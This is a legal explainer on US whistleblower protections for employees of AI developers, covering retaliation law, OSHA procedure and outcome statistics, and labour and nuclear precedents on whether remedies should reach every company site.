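# Whistleblower protection for employees of AI developers, and whether remedies should reach every company site

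## How whistleblower law works, and what it offered AI employees before 2024

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, usually their own employer, to a person or office able to act on it. Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to retaliate, which means to dismiss, demote, threaten or otherwise harm a worker because of a report the law protects. The United States has no single whistleblower protection statute. Congress has legislated industry by industry, often after a disaster or a scandal, and the states have added general laws that vary widely in scope.

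AI developers are companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees run the tests that show what a model can do, and may learn of a danger before any regulator or customer does. Yet no American whistleblower law was written specifically for these employees until California passed SB 53 in 2025. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is still pending.

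Protection also depends on the remedy a worker gets after winning. Suppose a researcher proves retaliation at one of a company's offices, but the people who make safety decisions and handle complaints all work at headquarters. An order could bind the employer only at that office (a site-limited remedy) or at all its workplaces, including those where nobody proved a violation (a company-wide remedy). Courts and agencies have disputed this choice in other industries since the 1940s, and no known ruling or bill settles it for AI developers.

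### Why a worker needs a statute

Almost everywhere in the United States, employment is "at will", which means either side may end it at any time, with or without a reason, unless a contract or a law provides otherwise. Without such an exception, an employer may dismiss an engineer for warning that a product is dangerous.

Some state courts have softened this. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a worker who had refused to take part in price-fixing sue over his dismissal because it offended public policy. But California courts look for that policy in a constitution, statute or regulation, so the doctrine offers little to a worker whose employer has broken no rule. New York's highest court declined to create even this limited exception. In *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983), it rejected such a claim from an accountant who alleged that the company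 had dismissed him for reporting false accounts, and it left any change to the legislature. A New York worker without a statute or contract to rely on therefore usually has no claim.

### The elements of a retaliation claim

A claim has several parts, and a worker who fails on one of them normally loses, however serious the danger was.

A whistleblower must belong to the group that the statute protects. Employees nearly always do, while contractors, former employees and job applicants sometimes do. Whether contractors are covered matters for AI because, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, developers often hire them for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) and safety evaluations.

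Her report must also concern a subject the law covers. Some laws list particular offences, such as securities fraud. Others cover any breach of law, and a few cover dangers to the public even if no one has broken a law. Most require only a reasonable belief, so a worker who is wrong about the facts is still protected if a sensible person with her knowledge could have believed the same.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. A statute may protect a report to a supervisor, to a government agency, or to both, and a worker who chooses the wrong recipient can lose an otherwise sound claim. None of the whistleblower statutes discussed here names journalists as recipients. A report that meets all the conditions of subject, recipient and belief is a protected disclosure.

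She must then show that the employer knew or suspected she had made the disclosure, that it later took action against her, and that the action was connected to the disclosure. She must also file within a time limit, which ranges from 30 days to several years.

### The contributing-factor test

Employers seldom write down that they are punishing a worker for a report, so much depends on how strong the link between the report and the punishment must be, and who has to prove it. In many employment cases, the worker must show that she would have kept her job had she stayed silent. Most modern federal whistleblower laws use a test that is easier for the worker, called the contributing-factor test. She must show that the report played some part in the harm. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. That standard is higher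 than "more likely than not" but lower than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt".

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a listed software company tells its compliance office that the annual report describes safety tests that nobody ran. Two months later, the company has to cut ten people from her department, and her manager scores everyone in it out of 100. She gets 61, below the cut-off of 65. The manager gave her two of the ten points for teamwork, with the note "went over my head to compliance".

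The note meets her part of the test because it shows that the report lowered her score. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. It cannot do so on these figures, because with full marks for teamwork she would have scored 69. If her total had instead been 50, full marks for teamwork would have raised it only to 58. The company would then have a good defence even though the report counted against her, provided the scores were genuine and not drawn up after the event.

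The burden of proof matters most when the records are unclear, as they usually are in real cases. If nobody can establish what would have happened, the side that had to prove it loses. The test puts that risk on the employer, which keeps the records and knows its own reasons.

The manager in the example may bear the engineer no grudge and may sincerely think that people who bypass their manager are poor colleagues. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered whether an employer is still liable in the absence of such a grudge. Trevor Murray, who wrote market research for the bank UBS, had complained that its traders were pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS dismissed him. As Kramer Levin's *The US Supreme Court Rules in Murray v. UBS That SOX Whistleblowers* recounts, a jury found that his complaint had contributed to the dismissal and that UBS had not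 shown it would have dismissed him anyway. The federal appeals court in New York overturned the verdict in 2022 because Murray had not proved "retaliatory intent", by which it meant a kind of animus.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on February 8, 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. A worker has to prove that the protected activity was a contributing factor, but not that the employer had retaliatory intent. The Court considered an intent requirement incompatible with a scheme that shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Justice Sotomayor, in a passage that the law firm Ogletree Deakins quotes, called evidence of animus one way of proving the link but "not the only way". Justice Alito, joined by Justice Barrett, added in a separate opinion that workers must still offer some proof of intent, in the sense of showing that the protected conduct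 was a reason for the employer's decision.

It is less certain how small a part a complaint can play in the decision and still count. The trial judge told the jury that a complaint contributes if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision, according to Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent*. That wording was challenged again when the case returned to the appeals court, so a worker cannot safely rely on it.

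### The Labor Department procedure

In 2000 Congress attached the contributing-factor test to a complaint procedure for aviation workers, in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the United States Code. The law covers airlines, aircraft makers and their contractors. It does not cover AI developers as such, but Congress has used it as a template for other whistleblower laws. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which investigates these complaints for the Labor Department, explains that the aviation rules and procedures also govern complaints by railway workers, who have 180 days to file (OSHA, 2015). The anti-retaliation law for employees of listed companies uses the aviation law's burdens of proof.

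OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* contains the full text. A worker has 90 days from the retaliation to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, or someone else may file it for her. The Secretary notifies the employer and the aviation regulator. Both halves of the contributing-factor test already apply at this stage, to screen complaints. The Secretary must dismiss the complaint without an investigation if the worker makes no initial showing that her report contributed to the harm, and must also stop if the employer can already prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

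If a complaint is not dismissed, the Secretary investigates it and should finish within 60 days of filing. The employer may respond in writing and present witness statements. If the Secretary finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, the Secretary issues a preliminary order with the findings. Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing; if neither does, the order becomes final and no court can review it. An objection does not suspend an order to reinstate the worker, so she can return to work while the case continues. After a hearing, the Secretary has 120 days to issue the final order, and the losing side then has 60 days to seek review in a federal appeals court. The parties may settle at any time before the final order if the Secretary agrees.

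The remedy clause is worded as mandatory. When the Secretary finds a violation, she "shall order the person who committed such violation" to "take affirmative action to abate the violation", reinstate the worker with back pay and her former terms of employment, and pay compensatory damages. If the worker asks, the order also covers the worker's costs, including lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. If the employer disobeys, the Secretary or the worker can ask a federal district court to enforce the order. If the Secretary brings the case, the court may grant an injunction, which orders a party to do something or stop doing it.

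The wording on abatement can be read narrowly or broadly. The "violation" is the retaliation against one employee, and on a narrow reading abating it means undoing what the employer did to her. But the clause already provides reinstatement and damages, which largely undo the retaliation, so on this reading the duty to abate would add almost nothing. A broader reading would also cover the practice behind the retaliation, such as a rule that punishes staff for going over a manager's head. The order runs against a "person", which includes a company, and the clause does not mention a workplace. The text alone therefore neither limits an order to one site nor clearly extends it to others.

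### The general laws an AI employee could use

Many AI developers have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers every industry. Under the 2026 text on the legal database Counsel Stack, an employee may disclose information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The section also forbids employers to make or enforce any policy that prevents such disclosures, so a company's written policy can itself break the law, regardless of how the company treats any one worker.

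LawAI identifies two limits in the section. It protects only employees, not contractors, and it covers reports of illegality but not reports of a serious danger to public health and safety. A workplace notice from a California state university, CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, also lists unsafe working conditions as a protected subject, but only with reference to the safety and health of employees. The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI thinks will not deter a company with revenue in the hundreds of millions. A worker can also sue for damages and an injunction.

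According to the summary on the legal website Legalfina, section 1102.5 does not cover revealing trade secrets. At an AI developer, the evidence of a danger may well be a trade secret, such as an unpublished test result or a description of how the company trained the model. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives some protection to a person who passes a trade secret in confidence to the government or to a lawyer, but that protection also depends on a suspected violation of law.

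New York's equivalent, section 740 of its Labor Law, was once narrower than California's. In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), the New York Appellate Division upheld the dismissal of a claim under a rule that required an actual violation of law that also created a substantial and specific danger to the public. Workers who made an honest and reasonable mistake about this were not protected. Amendments that took effect in January 2022 loosened the test. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, requires only a reasonable belief, either that the employer is breaking a law or that its activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The definition of an employee now includes former employees and independent contractors who are not themselves employers.

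Section 740 protects a worker who complains to a supervisor, objects, or refuses to take part. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She may skip that step if, for instance, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and will do nothing. She has two years to sue and may have a jury trial. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, punitive damages for wilful or malicious retaliation, and an injunction against continued violation. Threats to report a worker or her family to the immigration authorities count as retaliation, which matters in an industry that employs many people on visas. The employer has a defence if it acted on grounds other than the report, and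 the court may order a worker to pay the employer's legal fees if her case had no basis in law or fact.

Two federal securities statutes protect whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be criminal fraud or breaches of securities law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. A report to a supervisor is enough to qualify. The worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can move the case to federal court if the department takes more than 180 days to decide it. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the protection to employees of private contractors to publicly traded companies. Google, Microsoft and Meta are publicly traded, but OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held before 2024, so their own staff generally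 could not rely on the act.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous. A worker can go straight to federal court, has years to do so, and can recover twice her lost pay. If her information leads the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to impose penalties of more than $1 million, she can also claim 10 to 30 per cent of the money. The act has some use at an unlisted developer, because private companies also sell shares and can commit securities fraud when they do.

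*Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) narrowed Dodd-Frank's protection considerably. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him before he had reported anything to the SEC. The Supreme Court held unanimously that he had no claim under Dodd-Frank, because the act defines a whistleblower as a person who provides information to the SEC. An employee who raises a concern inside the company first, as company policies tend to advise, therefore has no Dodd-Frank protection if the company dismisses them before they report to the SEC. A separate SEC rule, 21F-17, forbids companies from impeding reports to the commission, and it became important to AI employees in 2024.

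Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 protects an employee who files a complaint or testifies "under or related to" that act, or who exercises a right under it, according to the text J. J. Keller reproduces. The act covers dangers to people at work, such as fumes in a data centre, rather than harm that a member of the public might do with a model's help. The employee has 30 days to complain of retaliation and cannot sue the employer herself under the section. If OSHA finds retaliation, the Secretary of Labor may sue on her behalf, as J. J. Keller's *Results of the investigation* explains, but does not have to.

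The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even if they have no union. It covers two researchers who jointly complain that the launch schedule forces them to work through the night. A lone researcher who objects to the product is in a much weaker position. Even a group can lose protection by attacking the product in public. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets ridiculing their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute with the station.

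The labour act also excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is anyone, whatever their job title, with authority to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such action, if the role requires independent judgement. A senior scientist who assigns work to four colleagues may legally be a supervisor, and people of that rank often have the clearest view of safety decisions.

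| Law | Does it cover contractors? | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No | No, apart from unsafe conditions for employees |
| New York Labor Law 740 (since 2022) | Yes, individuals who are not themselves employers | Yes, if "substantial and specific" |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes, employees of a listed company's contractors | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Doubtful: anyone may report, but the retaliation clause concerns employment | No |
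| OSH Act, section 11(c) | No | Only hazards to workers |
| National Labor Relations Act | No | Only as part of joint action over working conditions |

### A lawful launch that a researcher thinks dangerous

A hypothetical researcher works at a privately owned developer in San Francisco in 2023. Her tests suggest that the company's next model would give a person with little training real help in making a pathogen. The company has seen her results but plans to launch anyway. No statute requires it to run such tests or act on them, and the launch would break no promise it has made to the public or investors. She writes a memo urging the head of research to delay the launch, then sends a copy to the state's Attorney General, and the company fires her.

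Section 1102.5 does not protect her because she can name no law that the launch would break. Sarbanes-Oxley does not bind her employer. A Dodd-Frank claim would need a suspected securities violation and a report to the SEC, and she has neither. Section 11(c) does not help because the danger is to the public, not to her colleagues at work. She acted alone on a matter other than working conditions, so the labour act does not protect her even if she supervises nobody. She might look for an illegality to attach to her concern, such as a misleading line in an advertisement, but her protection would then depend on the advertising rather than on the pathogen that worried her.

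If she worked in the same company's New York office, her memo to the head of research would be a protected disclosure under section 740, provided that her belief was reasonable and a court accepted the danger as substantial and specific. Her letter to the Attorney General would probably qualify too, because she told a superior first, though how long she had to wait for an answer could be disputed. A freelance red-teamer in the New York office would have the same rights, but would have none of them under section 1102.5 in San Francisco. The word "specific" is still a weak point in New York. An employer's lawyers would contest it, because a forecast that some unknown person may one day misuse a model is much less definite than a leaking tank.

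LawAI considers the lack of protection for reporting lawful dangers particularly significant for AI, because new risks from the technology often involve no clear violation of the law. This was the main gap in protection before 2024, and it was widest in California, where much of the American AI industry works.

### How complaints end

The value of a right to complain to OSHA depends on how the agency handles complaints. OSHA's latest breakdown of outcomes covers fiscal year 2023, and the Labor Department's data catalogue entry, last modified in March 2026, still links to that table. That year, OSHA recorded 3,649 determinations under all the whistleblower statutes it then enforced.

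| Outcome, fiscal year 2023 | All statutes | OSH Act | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding for the worker | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Settled | 868 | 675 | 17 |
| Dismissed | 2,154 | 1,550 | 73 |
| Withdrawn | 562 | 451 | 10 |
| Taken to federal court by the worker | 42 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 3,649 | 2,688 | 114 |

Dismissals make up 59 per cent of the total and settlements 24 per cent. Findings for the worker make up 0.6 per cent, down from 1.5 per cent in 2018. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the most relevant of these laws for employees of a listed AI company, nine of the 803 determinations from 2018 to 2023 were findings for the worker, or about 1.1 per cent.

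The table does not separate complaints that failed on the evidence from those that were filed too late or by people the statute did not cover, so these figures do not show that three complaints in five were baseless. Many of the strongest cases presumably settle, usually without a finding that the employer broke the law. A settlement brings wider changes to the company's conduct only if the employer agrees to them. Orders against an unwilling employer are rare at this stage, as are occasions to argue over how far such an order should reach.

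OSHA has published case counts for fiscal year 2025 but has not broken them down by outcome. It received 14,125 complaints, opened 3,352 cases and completed 3,245 investigations. The average pending case was 151 days old, while the aviation statute allows 60 days. The whistleblower staff had shrunk from 145 in 2023 to 114 while the number of cases rose, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, which was written for employers. OSHA warns in its budget request that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards because they fear that an investigation will take too long. This would add to the chilling effect, in which workers stay silent after seeing a colleague punished for speaking.

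The same request proposes to keep OSHA responsible for only section 11(c) and to move the other 24 statutes, including Sarbanes-Oxley, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. Conn Maciel Carey considered the practical effect unknown because the department had issued no guidance on how the new office would work.

### What a court or agency can order

Money is the most common remedy: back pay, compensation for other losses, legal costs and, under some laws, punitive damages. Reinstatement returns the worker to her job or an equivalent one. After a bitter dispute, many people would rather have money, and New York lets courts award future pay instead of reinstatement.

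Other orders concern how the employer treats its staff. The employer may have to notify employees, by a posted notice or email, of their rights and often of what it did wrong. New York requires every employer to post a notice of rights under section 740, even without a violation. An order may also require policy changes, for example removing a confidentiality rule that blocks reports to the government, or no longer letting managers handle complaints about themselves. An independent monitor may also check for a fixed period whether the company is complying, and report to the court or agency.

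Notices, policy changes and outside monitors affect people other than the worker who won the case, so whoever writes the order has to decide which of the employer's workplaces it covers. If headquarters wrote the unlawful policy for every office, an order limited to one site leaves that policy in force at the others. Extending the order to every site, however, binds workplaces where no one has proved a violation.

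## From 1941: when labour-law orders reach workplaces where no violation was proved

Labour law has the longest record of disputes over whether an order should bind one workplace or all of them. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the National Labor Relations Act, has often ruled on employers with dozens or hundreds of sites. Most of its cases concern unions rather than safety warnings, but they are relevant to whistleblowing because in many of them an employer punished people for speaking up and their colleagues saw it.

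The Board's general counsel prosecutes a case before an administrative law judge, who recommends an order that the Board may adopt or change. A federal appeals court then decides whether to enforce it. A typical order requires the employer to cease and desist from the violation, reinstate anyone it unlawfully dismissed, and post a notice at work promising to respect employees' rights. Posting a notice is a small burden, but the cease-and-desist requirement is more serious because an employer that disobeys it after a court has enforced it can be held in contempt of court.

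### How closely an order must fit the violation

In *National Labor Relations Board v. Express Publishing Co* (1941), the Supreme Court limited what the Board could forbid. A publisher had refused to bargain with a union, and the Board had ordered it to refrain from other violations of the National Labor Relations Act too. According to the syllabus, the Board cannot forbid all violations of the act merely because it has proved one. It can forbid other violations only if they resemble the proven one or the employer's past conduct shows a danger that it will commit them. The order must also state with reasonable specificity what the employer has to do or avoid, since courts may have to enforce it through contempt proceedings.

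That ruling concerned kinds of conduct rather than places, but similar reasoning limits how many parties an order can cover. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, cited the ruling when discussing orders against unions. To protect every employer from a union, and not only the one the union harmed, the Board needs evidence of a "generalized scheme" to break the law against all of them.

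The Board set its own standard for broad orders in *Hickmott Foods* (1979). Under that standard, the Board may forbid an employer to violate the act "in any other manner" only if the employer has shown a proclivity to violate it or has engaged in misconduct so egregious or widespread that it demonstrates a general disregard for employees' fundamental rights.

A broad order in this sense can still apply to a single building, because the range of conduct it covers is separate from the number of workplaces. Both were in dispute in a Postal Service case before the Tenth Circuit (2007), a regional federal appeals court. The administrative law judge had recommended a broad order and notices at every postal facility in Albuquerque. The Postal Service objected to both. It relied on *Hickmott* to argue against the broad wording, on the ground that a few low-level supervisors had committed the violations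 at one location. Employers with many sites often make this argument, and whether it succeeds depends on the evidence about the people above those supervisors.

### The J.P. Stevens textile plants

J.P. Stevens employed about 28,000 workers at 43 textile plants in North and South Carolina, according to the Fourth Circuit's *J. P. Stevens & Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1968). A union began recruiting there in 1963, and many new members wrote to their managers to say they had joined. Stevens posted their names on the plant bulletin boards.

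Syfert's *J. P. Stevens & Co. v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd* reproduces the Second Circuit's 1967 opinion on what followed. At one plant, the company posted the names of seven employees in August 1963 and dismissed three of them within two days. Two others asked their supervisors how to leave the union, and they kept their jobs. The company dismissed the remaining two within a month. One of them, William Aldridge, had worked there for nine years without a written reprimand.

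The Board found violations at 20 of the 43 plants, including 71 unlawful dismissals. Its order covered all 43 and required Stevens to post a notice, mail it to every employee, have a company official read it aloud to the assembled staff, and give the union access to the bulletin boards for a year.

The court kept the posting and mailing requirements for all 43 plants. Stevens had committed flagrant violations at each of the 20 plants where the union had campaigned, so workers at the other 23 could expect the same treatment if the union came to them. The plants were in one region, and the evidence showed that individual plants did not set policy alone. The Board had also found that the company's practices were so well publicised that they must have intimidated workers at the others.

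The judges were less willing to make company officials read the notice aloud, which they thought somewhat humiliating. They limited the reading to the 20 plants and let the company have the Board's staff do it instead. They struck out the union's access to the bulletin boards because the Board had not shown that the union needed it. The parts of a single order can therefore cover different workplaces, and here the measures that covered the most workplaces were also the least intrusive.

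By 1969 Stevens was in its fifth case, which concerned two of its roughly 70 plants, both in Dublin, Georgia. Chief Judge Brown (1969), in *J. P. Stevens & Co., Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, upheld mailing, reading aloud, a year's access to the bulletin boards, and an order to give the union employees' names and addresses. He relied heavily on the company's record in the Carolinas to justify these stronger measures, but the Board had confined them all to the two Georgia plants.

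Ten years later the Board did impose a corporate-wide order on Stevens, and the Fourth Circuit enforced it in 1980. But courts did not approve every broad order against an employer with a bad record. The Fifth Circuit enforced corporate-wide relief against Florida Steel in 1976, but Judge Pointer (1980), in *Florida Steel Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board*, found another order against the company "impermissibly broad under the circumstances" and sent it back to the Board.

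### The Beverly nursing homes

Beverly ran nursing homes across the United States and openly opposed unions, as the law allows. In its disputes with the Board, it avoided a nationwide order in one case and received one in the next.

In the first case, the Board found more than 130 violations at 33 of Beverly's 985 homes between 1986 and 1988 and issued a nationwide order. The Second Circuit refused to enforce the nationwide part. Judge Winter (1994), in *Torrington Extend-A-Care Employee Ass'n v. N.L.R.B*, wrote that an order must remedy harm rather than punish. A corporate-wide order is remedial if the evidence suggests that the employer will break the law at a substantial number of other sites, or if employees at other sites know of the violations and may be deterred from using their rights. A worker who relies on the second ground, the chilling effect, need not predict what the employer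 will do next.

Beverly's record met neither condition. Of the 27 employees who unlawfully lost their jobs or were refused rehire, 17 were involved in a single incident at one home. Beverly had reinstated those 17 with full back pay in less than four months, and the manager responsible had left. Individual homes handled most employment decisions, which never went above the divisional level. The violations were mostly less serious and occurred at about 3 per cent of the homes, which did not prove a general tendency to break the law.

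Winter contrasted this with an earlier ruling of his court, *S.E. Nichols* (1988), about a chain of stores whose president controlled labour policy and had personally helped spread threats. The court had enforced an order for notices at the eight stores under a district supervisor who was behind several of the violations. An order can thus cover a manager's area of responsibility, which may be larger than one site and smaller than the company.

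The second ruling on Beverly came from the Seventh Circuit and covered violations at 27 homes, when the company operated 895. Judge Wood (2000), in *Beverly California Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board*, listed four factors: the number of violations compared with the number of unaffected sites, how serious the violations were, how far the company controlled or caused them, and how widely employees knew of them. She cited the 1980 Stevens ruling as support for corporate-wide relief in principle.

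Beverly pointed out that the Board had found violations at 54 homes since 1986, only 6 per cent of Beverly's homes. The Board replied that only about a tenth of the homes had unionised employees, and that it had found violations at roughly 15 per cent of those. Beverly had also broken the law during two of the five union elections held in 1990. Wood found such figures of limited use.

Wood gave most weight to the conduct of regional managers. Headquarters set labour policy, and the Board had seen regional staff go to one home after another, as soon as a union began organising there, to make sure that local managers carried out that policy. She saw nothing wrong with central organisation in itself, but because the central policy led lower-level managers to commit violations, the Board did not have to go from site to site "waiting for the next shoe, and the next shoe, to drop".

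The court nevertheless sent the order back because much of it merely listed incidents at particular homes. Two paragraphs addressed to the whole corporation concerned one named employee, Julie Schriner, whom Beverly had suspended for three days after she interrupted a meeting. The Board had to separate the provisions that should apply company-wide from those that should apply to a single home. Its general counsel then drafted a new company-wide order, as the Seventh Circuit later recounted, and in 2001 the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling.

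By then the Board had another Beverly case, about 20 homes in Pennsylvania, and it wrote two notices. One described the local violations and went to those 20 homes and the corporate offices that oversaw them. A broader notice went to all roughly 950 homes. Judge Henderson (2003), in *Beverly Health & Rehabilitation Services, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, upheld both, although her court overturned two of the Board's findings of violations. The 20 homes were about 2 per cent of the total, less than the 3 per cent that had failed to justify a nationwide order in 1994. But the company now had a long history of violations, and the Board could name the senior people involved. Donald Dotson, the vice president for labour, had himself decided to keep the union out of the homes.

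### Guardsmark and the company handbook

Guardsmark supplied security guards across the country and gave all its uniformed employees the same handbook. Under its rules, guards could not complain to clients, solicit or hand out literature while on duty or in uniform, or "fraternize" with colleagues. A union brought charges over events in the San Francisco office.

The administrative law judge found only the ban on complaints to clients unlawful, and recommended a notice in San Francisco. The Board also found the solicitation rule unlawful and ordered notices at every office in the country. The D.C. Circuit agreed with the Board on both rules and also held the fraternisation rule unlawful. Guardsmark objected that nobody had shown it had ever used the rules against protected activity. In *Guardsmark, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board*, Judge Tatel (2007) answered that keeping a rule likely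 to silence employees can be a violation even if the company never enforces it.

Guardsmark had given the handbook to employees nationwide, so it had committed the violation nationwide, and Tatel held that only a remedy "extending as far as the company-wide violation" could repair the damage. He did not need a history of earlier offences or evidence about regional managers. The company had explained the solicitation rule to some of the San Francisco staff, but this did not cure the problem because guards elsewhere still had only the handbook. The Board has changed its test for unlawful work rules at least twice since 2007, but a rule that fails the applicable test is still in effect wherever the employer keeps it.

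### A rule, a campaign or a local act

| Case | Workplaces | Where the Board found violations | Evidence of central direction | Reach the court accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Stevens, 1967 | 43 | 20 | Plants did not set policy alone | Notices at all 43, reading aloud at 20 |
| J.P. Stevens, 1969 | About 70 | 2 | Violations across the company in earlier cases | The 2 plants, as the Board had ordered |
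| Beverly, 1994 | 985 | 33 | Little, as homes made most decisions | The 33 homes |
| Beverly, 2000 | 895 | 27 | Regional managers carried out corporate policy | All homes in principle, with the wording sent back |
| Beverly, 2003 | About 950 | 20 | Named officials at headquarters and in the region | All homes |
| Guardsmark, 2007 | Offices nationwide | Wherever the handbook applied | One handbook for all uniformed staff | All offices |

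The source of the violation explains these results better than the share of workplaces with violations does. If an employer maintains an unlawful written rule everywhere, a company-wide remedy requires little proof beyond the rule and a record of who received it. A campaign directed from headquarters can also justify a company-wide remedy, but that takes far more evidence, such as repeated violations, senior managers' involvement, and what employees at other sites knew.

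Misconduct by one local manager normally leads to a remedy limited to that site, even in a company with a record like Beverly's. In *Beverly Health and Rehabilitation Services, Inc* (2007), which concerned a single home in Oneonta, Alabama, the NLRB described "discrete violations at an individual facility" and ordered only its traditional remedies.

Many cases fall between a company-wide campaign and a local act. A local manager may punish someone because he believes, correctly, that headquarters would approve, though nobody there has said so. Without documents or witnesses from headquarters, this looks like a local act, and the order doesn't cover the other sites. It is therefore easier to get an order covering every site against an employer that writes its policy down than against one that lets managers guess what it wants.

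Two differences call for caution in applying these rulings to whistleblower law. First, the labour act empowers the Board to order whatever affirmative action "will effectuate the policies" of the act, and those policies protect employees in general. The duty to abate "the violation" in the aviation whistleblower law can be read more narrowly, as covering only one worker's case. Second, appeals courts defer heavily to the Board's choice of remedy. An employee who sues her employer in an ordinary court has no agency decision for the court to defer to, so she would probably have to justify a company-wide order more fully.

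### Starbucks, Amazon and Google

More recently, the Board's lawyers sought nationwide relief against Starbucks. After the company dismissed a union supporter in Ann Arbor, Michigan, the lawyers asked a federal court for a temporary injunction while the Board considered the case. In February 2023 the judge ordered Starbucks to reinstate her and to stop dismissing union supporters anywhere in the country. About a week later he amended the order to cover only the Ann Arbor store. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court made such temporary injunctions harder to obtain. No known appeals ruling has upheld a nationwide order against Starbucks or Amazon.

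In a December 2021 settlement, Amazon agreed to tell its warehouse workers across the country about their right to organise. The charges came from Chicago and New York and challenged a rule that barred these workers from staying on the premises for more than 15 minutes before or after a shift. Like the Guardsmark handbook, the rule applied far beyond the places where workers had complained.

Google's settlement with the Board in September 2019 was narrower. It followed several complaints, including one from a former engineer who said the company had punished him for expressing his views at work. Google agreed to post a notice of employees' rights at one site, its headquarters in Mountain View, California. Because the parties negotiated that location, the settlement does not show what the Board could have required at Google's other offices. It is still a rare example of a Board remedy at a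 company that also develops large AI models.

Wider orders now depend partly on the Board's general counsel, because employees cannot prosecute a case before the Board themselves. In 2021 the general counsel told staff to seek the fullest remedies available. Her acting successor withdrew that instruction in February 2025. The Board also had too few members to decide cases for most of that year, until the Senate confirmed new ones in December. Neither development overturned the appeals court rulings on Beverly and Guardsmark.

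## From the 1990s: orders to protect safety reporting in nuclear power, rail and freight

The labour board protects employees mainly because they have a right to organise. Safety regulators have another reason to act against retaliation, because they rely on employees to report faults that inspectors miss. Since the 1990s, regulators of nuclear power and railways have therefore sought both compensation for individual workers and changes in how companies treat staff who raise concerns. In a road freight case about dangerous forklifts rather than retaliation, the Labor Department asked a judge for an order covering every site of one employer. The case raised the question of whether a law that does not mention other sites allows such an order.

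### The nuclear rule on employee protection

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants in the United States. Its employee-protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids plant operators and their contractors to discriminate against an employee for raising safety concerns. An employee seeking reinstatement or back pay must go to the Labor Department, under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The NRC itself can fine the company and can amend, suspend or revoke the licence that each reactor needs.

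Since May 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also expected each operator to maintain a "safety conscious work environment". Its *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996) describes this as one in which employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. The operator must also review those concerns promptly, give priority to those most important to safety, resolve them and report back to the employee.

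A company can fall short of this expectation without a proven case of retaliation, because the test includes what employees fear and what happens to their reports. But the expectation comes from a policy statement, which, unlike the rule, does not bind operators, so the NRC needs an order to impose it on a particular company.

### Millstone, 1996: an order for one site

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, part of the Northeast Utilities group, operated three reactors on one site, the Millstone plant in Waterford, Connecticut. By early 1996 the company had shut down all three because of design and operating problems, according to the transcript of a 1999 Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting.

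The company's own studies since 1991 had already found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. A review in January 1996 found that many of the same problems remained because the company had not properly carried out the earlier recommendations. An NRC team then looked back over ten years and found that employees had taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, which suggested to the team that the company's internal reporting channel was not working. Employees also believed that managers responsible for discrimination escaped proper discipline.

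On October 24, 1996, the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan within 60 days for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and to begin carrying it out. Within 30 days, the company also had to propose an independent organisation to oversee the plan, staffed by people who had never worked on the activities they would be checking. It had to do both before restarting any reactor. The monitor had free access to the site, audited the company's investigations of harassment, surveyed employees, and reported at least quarterly to the company and the NRC at the same time. If a worker brought it a safety concern but would not approach either the company or the NRC, the monitor had to pass the concern to the NRC and limit who learned the worker's name.

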